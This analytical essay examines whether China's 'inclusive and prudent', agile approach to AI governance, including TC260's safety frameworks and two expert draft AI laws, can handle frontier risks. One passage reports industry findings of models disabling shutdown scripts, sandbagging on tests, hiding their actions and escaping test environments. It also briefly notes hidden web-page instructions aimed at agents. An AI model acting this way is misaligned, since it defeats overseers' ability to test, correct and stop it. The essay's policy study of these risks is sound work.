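# Is China's "inclusive and prudent," agile approach to AI governance adequate for frontier risks?

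## What is "inclusive and prudent" regulation, and why does Xue Lan favour agile governance for AI?

Inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管) is the Chinese government's standard approach to new industries. Regulators let a new technology develop and accept that firms will make mistakes, but they monitor the technology and enforce minimum safety standards. The government developed this approach while regulating ride-hailing, shared bicycles and online finance, and has applied it to generative AI since 2023. Officials and scholars often pair it with agile governance (敏捷治理), under which the state adjusts its guidance and rules quickly and repeatedly as a technology changes, instead of writing detailed laws in advance. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is a prominent Chinese advocate of agile governance for AI. He chairs the national expert committee on AI governance,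 and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

The businesses that shaped this approach did harm mostly by losing people's money or blocking pavements. It is much less clear that the approach suits frontier risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable general-purpose models. The main ones are large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Singer and colleagues use "frontier AI risks" in roughly this sense, for catastrophic risks tied to the most advanced systems. Much of Chinese AI regulation deals with illegal content, privacy and discrimination, which mostly fall outside this definition.

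### What the principles mean

In *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, a study of the principle's legal logic, the legal scholar Liu Quan (2022) writes that inclusive prudence requires government to give new kinds of business time to develop and room for trial and error. It also requires government to step in at a suitable time and to a suitable degree, according to the size of the public risk. Liu insists that officials may not drop supervision in the name of tolerance, and that a few early problems do not justify a clampdown.

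Agile governance concerns how officials change rules that are already in place. Chinese documents often mention it alongside tiered regulation (分类分级), in which officials sort AI systems by type and level of risk and set stricter duties for the higher levels.

A regulator can follow one of these principles without following the others, though people tend to treat them as a single attitude. A ministry that rewrote a harsh licensing rule every month would be agile but not at all tolerant. Ignoring a new industry for ten years would be tolerant, and sorting AI systems into risk levels once and never revisiting the list would be risk-based, but neither would be agile. Officials can therefore address frontier risks by being strict with a handful of dangerous models while still following every one of these principles, though whether they have been strict is a separate question.

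### From shared bicycles to generative AI

Liu traces the idea to a State Council work plan of May 2016. It allowed officials to monitor an internet or sharing-economy business and let it grow when they could not yet tell where it was heading, but required them to regulate strictly when the potential risk was large. The full phrase first appeared in January 2017, in a State Council document on new sources of growth. In his Government Work Report that March, Premier Li Keqiang promised rules for emerging industries in the same tolerant and prudent spirit.

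In a June 2017 speech carried by the news site Huanqiu (2017), Li credited the approach with the fast and healthy growth of e-commerce, mobile payment and shared bicycles. We can't know how these sectors would have grown under early regulation, but Liu gives an example consistent with Li's claim. When the messaging app WeChat became popular, people worried about online speech, payments and the small traders using it, and the authorities decided to watch for a while before writing rules. A year after the speech, Li said that the government did not want to put new sectors in a regulatory "straitjacket" from the start. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) records his condition that the newcomers stay within the law and not harm national security or the public good.

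The slogan of "inclusive and prudent" regulation became a legal rule in January 2020, when the State Council's regulations on the business environment, *优化营商环境条例* (2019), took effect. Article 55 requires government departments to apply this approach to new technologies, industries and business models. They must write rules that fit each type, leave enough room for development, and ensure quality and safety. They may not simply ban an innovation or leave it unregulated.

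Two nearby articles matter as much for AI, though lawyers quote them less. Article 39 forbids officials to create a new permit where the market, or supervision during and after the activity, can deal with the problem, or to introduce one under another name, such as filing or registration. Article 54 makes random inspection the norm in market supervision but reserves full-coverage supervision for special sectors that directly affect public safety or people's lives and health. Together, the articles discourage approval in advance but allow closer supervision of dangerous activities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen seems a good candidate for that closer supervision, but someone would still have to designate it for such treatment.

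In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator, and six other agencies applied the formula to generative AI. Article 3 of their interim measures for generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), gives development and security equal weight and adopts regulation that is inclusive, prudent and tiered. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a client note on the measures, found the final text far more accommodating than the April draft, partly because it no longer covered research and internal use. That exemption is sensible for a start-up building a chatbot, but less obviously so for a laboratory whose most dangerous model may be one it has not released.

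Agile governance entered AI policy through an expert committee that Xue chairs. In June 2019 the committee published eight governance principles for responsible AI, the last of which was agile governance. The committee wanted people to find and resolve risks promptly as the technology developed, and to keep researching the risks of more advanced future AI. The Chinese idea of agile governance therefore included foresight from the beginning.

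Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, gave a more recent version in China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026). Wang argued that governance means road signs and guardrails, not "stepping on the brakes". He also wanted the state to set mandatory standards for high-risk uses and to define red lines, which in AI policy usually means capabilities or behaviours that a system must never have. But the high-risk uses he named were self-driving cars and medical AI, and he mentioned loss of control only when discussing international cooperation. Classifying risk by use works for a product with one purpose, but it fits badly with a general-purpose model, whose most dangerous use may be one that nobody sells.

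### Xue's case for agility

Xue's argument begins with the speed of technological change. In a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which Pekingnology (2026) published in English, he said that large models had been around for only two or three years. Governments have to be rigorous and deliberate when they write laws, so governance tends to lag behind technology. Earlier societies had decades, sometimes a century, to absorb an invention, but a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami".

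The next step in the argument is that regulators have limited knowledge. Liu, who cites a 2019 paper on agile governance by Xue and Zhao Jing, explains this more fully than Xue does in recent interviews. Liu argues that firms know more about a new business than regulators do, and that regulators have a limited grasp of where it is going. Xue says that AI's development is highly uncertain and that past experience will not solve the new problems.

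Liu argues that if officials write rules before they understand a business, the rules may cover too much and stifle it, or cover too little and leave much of it in a legal grey area. His best example is ride-hailing, to which regulators applied the taxi permit system. Under rules from 2016, the platform, the driver and the car each needed a licence, and some cities added conditions on the driver's household registration and schooling or on the car's engine size. Drivers broke these rules on a large scale. The courts also had trouble with ride-hailing. In 2017, judges in Jinan agreed that a driver named Chen Chao had run an unlicensed taxi, but they cancelled his fine of 20,000 yuan because the service met a public need and did little harm.

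In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, a speech at Tsinghua, Xue (2026) uses the history of the car to argue that repeated correction works better than trying to write complete rules in advance. For the first decade or two after Karl Benz's prototype, cars were toys for the rich. Between about 1910 and 1945 they entered ordinary life, and driving licences, traffic lights, traffic laws, insurance and petrol stations developed alongside them, each prompting changes in the others. No legislature in 1890 could have written the traffic code of 1945. Xue wants AI to develop in the same way, with audits, certification, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and what he calls dynamic governance mechanisms. He also wants values such as fairness and transparency to become measurable, enforceable technical requirements.

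This case is persuasive for most uses of AI. A hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's chatbot will fail in ways that patients and customers notice, and a regulator who revises the rules after seeing a few failures will probably improve them. The car analogy is less persuasive for rare and extreme harms. Crashes happen one at a time and in public, so lawmakers could revise traffic law in response. The larger effects Xue describes, the suburbs and the geopolitics of oil, were much harder to change afterwards.

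In the Pekingnology interview, Xue sorts AI risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society at large. He calls loss of control "the most concerning one" and says that both it and misuse have already begun to emerge. He believes humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems. He also says AI could come to improve itself in a continuous cycle without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. He calls this a stage "that must be avoided". He had already joined a discussion of advanced AI's dangers that US Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill in May 2026.

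These strong views are slightly at odds with the rest of his position. "Must be avoided" is a prohibition set in advance rather than a rule that officials discover by trial and error. Xue does not say what test would show that a developer is approaching that stage, or which body would intervene. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, he explained the worry about self-improvement but did not answer the question.

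### What waiting cost in online lending

Peer-to-peer lending is the standard Chinese example of regulatory tolerance going wrong. Platforms matched savers directly with borrowers over the internet. The first, Paipaidai, opened in 2007. Regulators were permissive, and Liu recounts that much of online finance needed no licence and sometimes no registration. This lending could reach people whom banks ignored, but it could also turn into illegal fundraising, fraud and money laundering. Regulators did not issue dedicated rules until 2016. A wave of platforms collapsed in 2018, investors lost heavily, and the authorities had closed the whole sector by the end of 2020.

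Liu judges that regulators were too tolerant and not prudent enough, but concedes that the right moment to step in was very hard to find. A defender of agility could fairly reply that nine years without dedicated rules is not agile. But the reasons for the delay apply to AI at least as strongly. Officials could not tell how the business would develop, and heavy penalties for misjudgment can push them into either doing nothing or regulating too much.

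The failure was survivable, and officials could learn from it, because of the kind of harm involved. The losses were financial, regulators could count them, and closing platforms stopped new ones from building up.

Chinese regulators can also move early. In 2017 seven agencies issued a single notice halting all initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling new digital tokens. Liu doubts that the ban was the best measure, given that Germany, Singapore and other countries sorted the tokens by type instead. Even so, the ban suggests that inclusive prudence does not simply mean leaving industry alone. However, it addressed illegal fundraising, a danger officials already knew well.

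### Harm that cannot be undone

Correction after the fact works only if regulators can see the harm and reverse it, and with frontier risks they may be able to do neither. They cannot rely on complaints to reveal that someone is using a model to help design a pathogen, and amending the rules would not end an outbreak. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so no authority can recall it once someone discovers a dangerous capability. Loss of control is worse still, because the operators can no longer correct the system.

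Liu describes a mild version of the problem in facial recognition. China adopted the technology early and widely but for a long time had no dedicated rules for it. In August 2021 the legislature gave face data special protection, but by then companies and agencies had collected a great deal of it, and people cannot change their faces. Liu also notes that once a technology is established and widely used, regulation may achieve little or become impossible.

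Xue's premise about speed makes his position harder to defend. If the technology comes like a tsunami and lawmaking stays deliberate, each correction will also come late, however many there are.

The best reply is that agile regulation was only ever meant to apply where minimum safety requirements are met. Liu discusses the "observation periods" that local governments grant to new businesses, which last one to two years in Jilin province. Many local rules deny these periods to anything that endangers public safety or people's lives and health. If a business breaches the minimum safety requirements during its observation period, regulators must act at once. The 2016 work plan already tied strict regulation to potential risk, so it can apply before anyone has been hurt. Sandboxes also help, because a contained trial can make a mistake small and reversible when it would otherwise have been large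 and permanent. In the Pekingnology interview, Xue also says that "advance preparation is essential".

This is a good answer in principle, and it rebuts the simplistic charge that the approach means waiting for a disaster. But the approach then depends entirely on defining the floor in advance. Food inspectors already know what contaminated milk looks like, whereas with a frontier model someone has to decide beforehand which capability is too dangerous, then test for it while the model is still under its developer's control. If regulators discover where the floor is only after a model has crossed it, they are back to correcting problems after the fact.

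Inclusive prudence could also weaken the floor through official discretion and leniency. Liu calls the principle a typical indeterminate legal concept, under which different officials may treat the same breach quite differently. Shanxi province lists 81 market-supervision penalties that inspectors may waive, and since 2021 national law has let officials spare some first offenders a penalty. This leniency is meant for minor breaches that do little harm, where it is humane and probably efficient, but with frontier risks the first serious breach may already do great harm.

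Whether the approach is adequate therefore depends on what is in place before a dangerous model is finished or released. That need not be a comprehensive AI law, since standards that officials revise every few months would do, provided that developers had to obey them. Five questions separate a real floor from a stated intention:

1. Does the system name the risk? General language about safety and controllability leaves a developer free to decide that it means offensive text.
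2. Does it set a threshold, meaning a capability or behaviour that someone can measure and at which stricter treatment begins?
3. Does it impose a binding duty before harm occurs? Voluntary commitments count for something, but a firm can drop them when a competitor pulls ahead.
4. Does someone independent check? If regulators know less than firms, as the case for agility assumes, a developer's own report is weak evidence. Liu wants third parties to assess even ordinary sandboxes, for fear that the firms will capture their regulators.
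5. Does an authority hold the power to stop training, release or operation, and could it use that power in time? For an open-weight model, "in time" means before publication.

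## What do China's current rules require against frontier risks?

China's binding AI rules apply mainly when a company offers a model to the public, and the tests they require are mostly for unacceptable answers. Officials and standards experts discuss cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in growing detail, but only in voluntary guidance. A laboratory can therefore obey every AI rule in force and still train, use and publish a dangerous model without any outsider testing the model's capabilities.

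### The binding rules

The interim measures of 2023 are still the centre of the system. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Under Article 17, providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC, a procedure Chinese officials call filing. Officials read this category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. Regulators can also require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a breach.

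TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out what the assessment covers in its 2024 basic security requirements for generative AI services, which later became a national standard. It listed 31 risks in five groups: content that offends "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A provider has to assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of a sample acceptably. TC260 also asked providers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But none of these are among the 31 risks, so a model can pass without being tested on them.

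This is still a real test with a pass mark, and developers take it before launch. Regulators could add questions about network intrusion or pathogens without new legislation. But question banks are a poor measure of cyberattack ability, which depends on what a model can do with tools over many hours. A model's refusal to answer a question in a chat is weak evidence about that.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The clause gives regulators a stronger legal basis for future rules but places no obligations on developers.

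One newer rule does apply to research and development. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics review, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that condition. However, a company may use its own committee or hire a service centre to do the review, and the supporting standards on how to assess risk have not yet been issued.

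Chinese regulators can write outright bans once they have decided that something is harmful. Their rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. No comparable ban covers models that can break into networks. The companion rules also show how industry's needs shape a final text. The draft would have required staff to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, but the final version requires "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact.

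On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy document on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first time China has systematically treated agents as a distinct subject of governance. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The document also lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. However, it was issued as "implementation opinions", which in Chinese practice guide ministries and industry but carry no penalties of their own.

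AI Safety in China traces the official response to OpenClaw, an agent program, which is a fair example of agile governance. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a first warning on 5 February 2026. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned in mid-March about hidden instructions on web pages and malicious plug-ins, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" a week later. TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering everything from installation to removal. Officials did all this in about two months, much faster than any legislature could have, but they acted after the program had spread widely, and most of what they produced was advice.

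### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Most of China's official thinking about frontier risks is in a framework that TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance and has revised every September since 2024. In version 1.0, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire outside resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

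Version 2.0 was more practical. TC260 added principles for grading risks and more detailed guidance for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 also wrote about a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In commentary reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the shift towards keeping AI under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

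TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies. The framework's first principle is to be inclusive and prudent while ensuring safety, and its second is risk-oriented, agile governance. The framework gives development and security equal weight but, in the same sentence, makes AI innovation the "first priority". Under the first principle, it calls for sandboxes that leave room for error, but also for timely measures against dangers to the public, national security and human survival.

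TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that its speed and direction may exceed what humans can foresee and control. It calls for attention and vigilance, which is milder than Xue Lan's view that humanity must avoid a continuous cycle of self-improvement. Citing industry reports, the committee describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of their test environments to raise their scores and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety testing. This is a problem for China's own filing system, which relies on developers' test results.

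TC260 warns that users may remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders find them hard to audit. It expects AI to lower the skill needed for complex cyberattacks, and separately discusses agents that attack a system on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. For catastrophic risks, it calls for active study of norms that people can agree on.

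Version 3.0 names the frontier risks well, but its grading system is harder to apply to a frontier model. In an appendix, TC260 sets out principles for grading risk by a system's setting, level of intelligence, and scale of use. Setting and scale would miss a dangerous model that a few engineers use inside one company, so the grade would depend almost entirely on the model's level of intelligence. A high general level is also only a rough proxy for a specific ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

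The appendix on agents is longer, with a risk management framework of about nine pages. In the main text, TC260 sorts agents' risks into misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Most of these are ordinary security failures. AI Safety in China notes that the committee's earlier 90-page report on agents also concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, though it included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

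The framework that sets these grades is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A Chinese firm that depends on the CAC's goodwill has good reason to follow a document that the CAC guided. But the pressure is strongest when the firm needs something from the regulator, which again means at public launch.

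China's system for testing AI is also incomplete. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of assessment, in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admits in the same report that regular professional testing of safety guardrails, and for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, is still missing and urgently needed.

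TC260's 2025 emergency response guide for generative AI services is also voluntary. It grades incidents by severity and describes how providers should prepare for, handle and review them. The guide is useful for a hosted service, which the provider can switch off, but much less useful once others have copies of the model.

### One model, from training to public launch

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model that can break into well-defended networks. The lab uses the model internally for some months, publishes the weights, and then offers a chatbot built on it.

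The ethics measures apply to training, so a committee should review the project before it starts. It is less clear whether the project would need the additional expert review. For AI, China's general science ethics rules of 2023 require that review only for systems that strongly influence people's behaviour or emotions, models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in settings that endanger safety or health. The list does not include cyberattack ability, and the laboratory may not know at the start that the model will have it, since such skills can emerge from general training in coding. Once training is under way, no rule requires the laboratory to test for the ability, report it or stop.

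The interim measures exempt internal use, so a laboratory that uses a model only internally does not have to file. If the model breaks into someone else's network, China's ordinary laws against hacking apply, though prosecutors may struggle to show intent if nobody ordered the attack. Until then, the laboratory has only guidance to follow. This gap is serious because TC260 itself reports models escaping from test environments, which are internal by definition.

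Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights, and China's AI rules hardly cover it. The interim measures regulate services, and publishing weights for others to run probably doesn't count as one. The Cybersecurity Law forbids supplying programs made specifically for intrusion, but a general-purpose model would most likely fall outside that wording. In a paper summarised by AI Safety in China, Tongji University legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe find that China lacks adequate mechanisms for assessing the risks of open-source models or tracking their spread. They do not think current models urgently need regulation, but they warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly, and they propose a permanent risk assessment centre.

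Version 3.0 may help a little at this step. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces a state television interview in which the interviewer says the framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. But those red lines apply to users, and a user planning an attack will not consult voluntary guidance first.

Export law could become China's first real check on publishing model weights. In October 2026 Beijing drafted new export controls on AI. If the final rules cover a new model's weights, the laboratory might need permission before publishing them. It is unclear whether officials would then check the model for cyberattack ability. AI Safety in China called the controls "not the end of open weight" in the headline of its October briefing.

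The full system applies only at the last step, the public chatbot, which is also the step regulators could most easily reverse. The laboratory must assess the service and file it, and the CAC can suspend it. The chatbot might well pass, because the assessment checks for forbidden content and the developer can train the model to decline requests for hacking help. Suspending it by then would also achieve little, since anyone could already have downloaded the weights.

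### Is Beijing taking a firmer line?

Official statements in 2026 suggest that the guidance may harden. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control", which makes stricter rules easier for regulators to justify. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants stronger security reviews, an early-warning supervision platform, and faster work on specific laws covering both AI research and its use. A law on research could close the gap at the first two steps of the case above.

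Chen focuses on political rumours, foreign espionage and data leaks through foreign AI products, and the cyberattacks he discusses are attacks on China. The Straits Times reports that he singled out two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. A minister with that worry could want to control Chinese laboratories tightly or to have them build the same capability sooner.

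Practical change is probably more likely to come from the standards committee, TC260. In March it set up an AI safety working group, WG9, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs come from the cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and two state testing bodies, so the people who would enforce a standard are helping to write it. Zhou told the first meeting that the group should anticipate frontier risks. The six priorities that TC260 published days later were more modest: the grading of AI applications, companies' security maturity, companion services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could lead to tests for dangerous capabilities, but the list includes no standard specifically for cyberattack or weapons risks.

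The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that China refused to slow AI development on Washington's terms after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" with Chinese cooperation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told the outlet that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". China could reject an American company's plan and still have strict rules at home, and few governments would let a foreign rival set their timetable. Still, the refusal fits TC260's ranking of innovation as the first priority, and it makes a rule that would hold back a leading Chinese laboratory look less likely.

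China and the United States launched an AI dialogue in May, and *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI came up again during Xi's three-day visit to the White House in September. These talks place no duty on developers, but they might make one easier to accept, because each side tends to justify its own pace of AI development by pointing at the other.

### Hopeful and sceptical readings

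*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, supports the more hopeful view. Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 of the framework as a roadmap for future standards and see in it growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. If they are right, the framework matters even though it is voluntary, because its purpose is to guide the work of standards-writers. The 31 content risks are a precedent, since they began as a technical document and became the test every public chatbot must pass.

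A sceptic can answer that the precedent concerned political content, which the Communist Party had strong reasons to control and had policed for decades. No comparable bureaucracy polices catastrophic misuse. Strict tests would also apply to the open-weight models that Chinese companies promote abroad. Officials may see less urgency, too. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, while Americans argue about whether it threatens humanity. Supervision would also be a large job. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models, although only a handful could be near the frontier.

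The hopeful reading seems right about what Chinese officials now worry about, and the sceptical reading about what they currently require of developers. In the two years between the first framework and the third, the descriptions of danger became far more specific, but the filing examination stayed focused on content. The requirements would start to match the worries if WG9 turned the passages on cyberattacks and loss of control into a test with a pass mark, and the CAC then required that test before a laboratory could publish a model's weights.

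## Would a comprehensive AI law deal with frontier risks better?

A comprehensive AI law could give Chinese regulators powers they now lack, most importantly to require a permit before a laboratory trains a dangerous model or publishes its weights. But scholars' drafts of such a law make limited use of permits, and one influential draft exempts open-source AI altogether.

China has no official text of a comprehensive AI law to assess. 杨 (2026), in *AI造成损害找不到责任方？*, reports that by 30 September 2026 the government had neither sent a bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, nor published a draft or a timetable. The best guide to what a law might contain is therefore the expert drafts, which are complete statutes that scholars write as proposals and have no legal force. Some expert drafts contribute directly to legislation, and others have no effect.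 According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of comments from a Stanford University project, scholars wrote a personal information protection law for a government office in 2005. The effort stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

### The model law and its negative list

The longest-running draft comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution. In August 2023, a team led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui released version 1.0 of its model law, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Version 3.0 followed in June 2025, and the team has since moved on to version 4.0.

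The draft's main tool is a negative list of activities that require a government permit. In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI explains that developers would need the permit before building a listed system as well as before releasing it. This matters more for frontier risks than anything else in the draft, because China's current AI rules apply mainly at public launch. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues) describes a system of licences and registration built around the list, so developers of unlisted systems would register instead of asking permission. A new National AI Office would run the system. Webster (2023), in *Forum*, presents the office as a way to prevent fragmented regulation.

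How well the law would deal with frontier risks then depends on what officials put on the list. Jason Zhou found that version 1.0 didn't explain how officials would compile it or how it would relate to existing ethics reviews. If the list included models able to find and exploit unknown software flaws, officials would catch a dangerous model early. If it included only sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, they could miss a general-purpose model.

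The CASS team singles out foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can be adapted to many uses. Under Article 43 of version 1.0, a developer of such a model must have an independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, produce a social responsibility report every year. Articles 25 and 50 call for human oversight and technical measures to keep AI under human control, including when it operates autonomously. Such outside scrutiny would be new, but a social responsibility report is not a test of what a model can do, and a laboratory could train and publish several models between reports.

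Version 4.0 is meant to go further. The team's outline of ten changes, summarised by AI Safety in China in spring 2026, addresses the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models. The team wants developers to monitor and assess their models throughout the life cycle, and to take technical measures against catastrophic crises arising from loss of control or cascading failures. Another change extends these duties to agents. The outline addresses the right danger, but the new duties would do most good if a bad test result automatically put a model on the negative list, because a developer that finds a problem would then need someone else's permission to continue.

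The CASS scholars' model law also includes elements of inclusive prudence. Version 3.0 has a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, tax incentives for smaller firms, incentives for open source and protection for whistleblowers. It also has a procedure for checking whether new and existing rules still fit the technology, which is close to writing agile governance into law. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the model law centralised and precautionary, whereas Jason Zhou calls its approach flexible and pragmatic. Both descriptions seem fair, since the law would be strict about whatever is on the list and relaxed about nearly everything else.

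### Zhang Linghan's Scholars' Proposal

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led the rival draft, which appeared in March 2024. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), adopts inclusive and prudent regulation by name in Article 4. Zhang told the Global Times that the draft could prevent security risks while guiding the industry's healthy development.

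Her group builds its stricter tier around "critical AI", which Article 50 defines by four routes:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models that reach "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use
- other cases that laws or regulations specify

The route for foundation models matters most here, and it has two weaknesses. Zhang's group gives no numbers, which is defensible because numbers set by regulators are easier to update than numbers in a statute. The more serious weakness, shared with TC260's grading principles, is that scale of use is one of the three measures. If a regulator interprets the route as requiring a model to meet all three, it could not designate a model used only by the laboratory's own staff.

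Developers and providers of critical AI would have to create a security management body, name a responsible person, prepare an emergency plan and tell users about the risks they find. They would also have to assess the system's risks at least once a year, which they could do themselves, and report to the regulator. Regulators would have their own checks, including random inspections, security tests and third-party audits. If critical AI caused damage, the provider would have to prove that it was not at fault, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

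All AI products, critical or not, would need a risk assessment before release. Under Article 42, the assessment would have to cover bias, effects on the public interest and individual rights, security risks, ethics review and the adequacy of safeguards. Developers would have to keep the report for three years, but Article 42 does not require them to submit it or wait for approval. Permits would be required only where another law or regulation had created them.

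Article 77 comes closest to dealing with loss of control. It covers "general AI", which the drafters define as AI with broad cognitive capabilities usable in multiple fields, so it probably includes today's leading models. Developers would have to make such systems safe and trustworthy through "value alignment" (training a system to act on human values) and other technical means. They would also have to assess safety regularly, based on the system's risks and capabilities, and send the results to the regulator. Unlike the critical AI rules, this duty to consider capabilities does not depend on how many people use the model. But the article does not specify any dangerous capabilities or any assessment result that would require a developer to stop.

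The exemptions would undo much of what these duties add. Under Article 95, the law would not apply to AI research or to free and open-source AI. Under Article 90, the provider of a closed foundation model would share liability if it knew, or should have known, that others were using the model illegally and did nothing, but providers of open-source models would not. Companies with an effective compliance system could also have administrative and even criminal penalties reduced or waived if they cooperated, and firms in regulatory pilots could receive liability relief.

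### How the two drafts compare

| | CASS model law | Scholars' Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for stricter treatment | A place on the negative list | Designation as critical AI |
| Duty before release | Permit for listed activities, registration for others | Risk assessment, which the developer may do itself |
| Regulator | A single National AI Office | Existing departments under a coordinating mechanism |
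| Sanction | Refusal of a permit; legal liability, with a safe harbour for generative AI | For serious breaches, up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, and suspension of business |
| Open-weight models | Incentives for open source | Exempt if free and open source |

The laboratory in the earlier example has a model that can break into well-defended networks. Under the CASS model law, the National AI Office could stop the laboratory at the start, but only if the negative list covered that capability or models of that general level. Otherwise, the laboratory could carry on after registering, as long as it arranged its yearly report and met whatever monitoring duties version 4.0 adds.

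Under the Scholars' Proposal, the laboratory could describe its internal work as research. If the regulator disagreed, Article 77 would require safety assessments and reports, which is more than the current rules require. Publishing the weights free of charge would then probably exempt the model from the law. A public chatbot built on the model would face the full set of duties, but regulators can already suspend such a chatbot. The draft would therefore leave the most dangerous step, publishing the weights, unregulated and write that gap into statute. It could even give a laboratory an incentive to publish a model that it would otherwise have to report.

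There is a reasonable case for the open-source exemption, since small developers and universities rely on open models and most of those models are harmless. Yue Zhu, who co-wrote the CASS model law, and colleagues set out the wider thinking in *China's emerging regulation toward an open future for AI*, published in *Science* in October 2025. The paper describes an emerging Chinese system that combines legal exemptions, efficient courts and regulatory experiments with protection against extreme risks, and it treats the two expert drafts as key references for that system. This combination works for nearly all open models, but for the few that pose an extreme risk themselves, lawmakers have to choose between the exemption and the protection.

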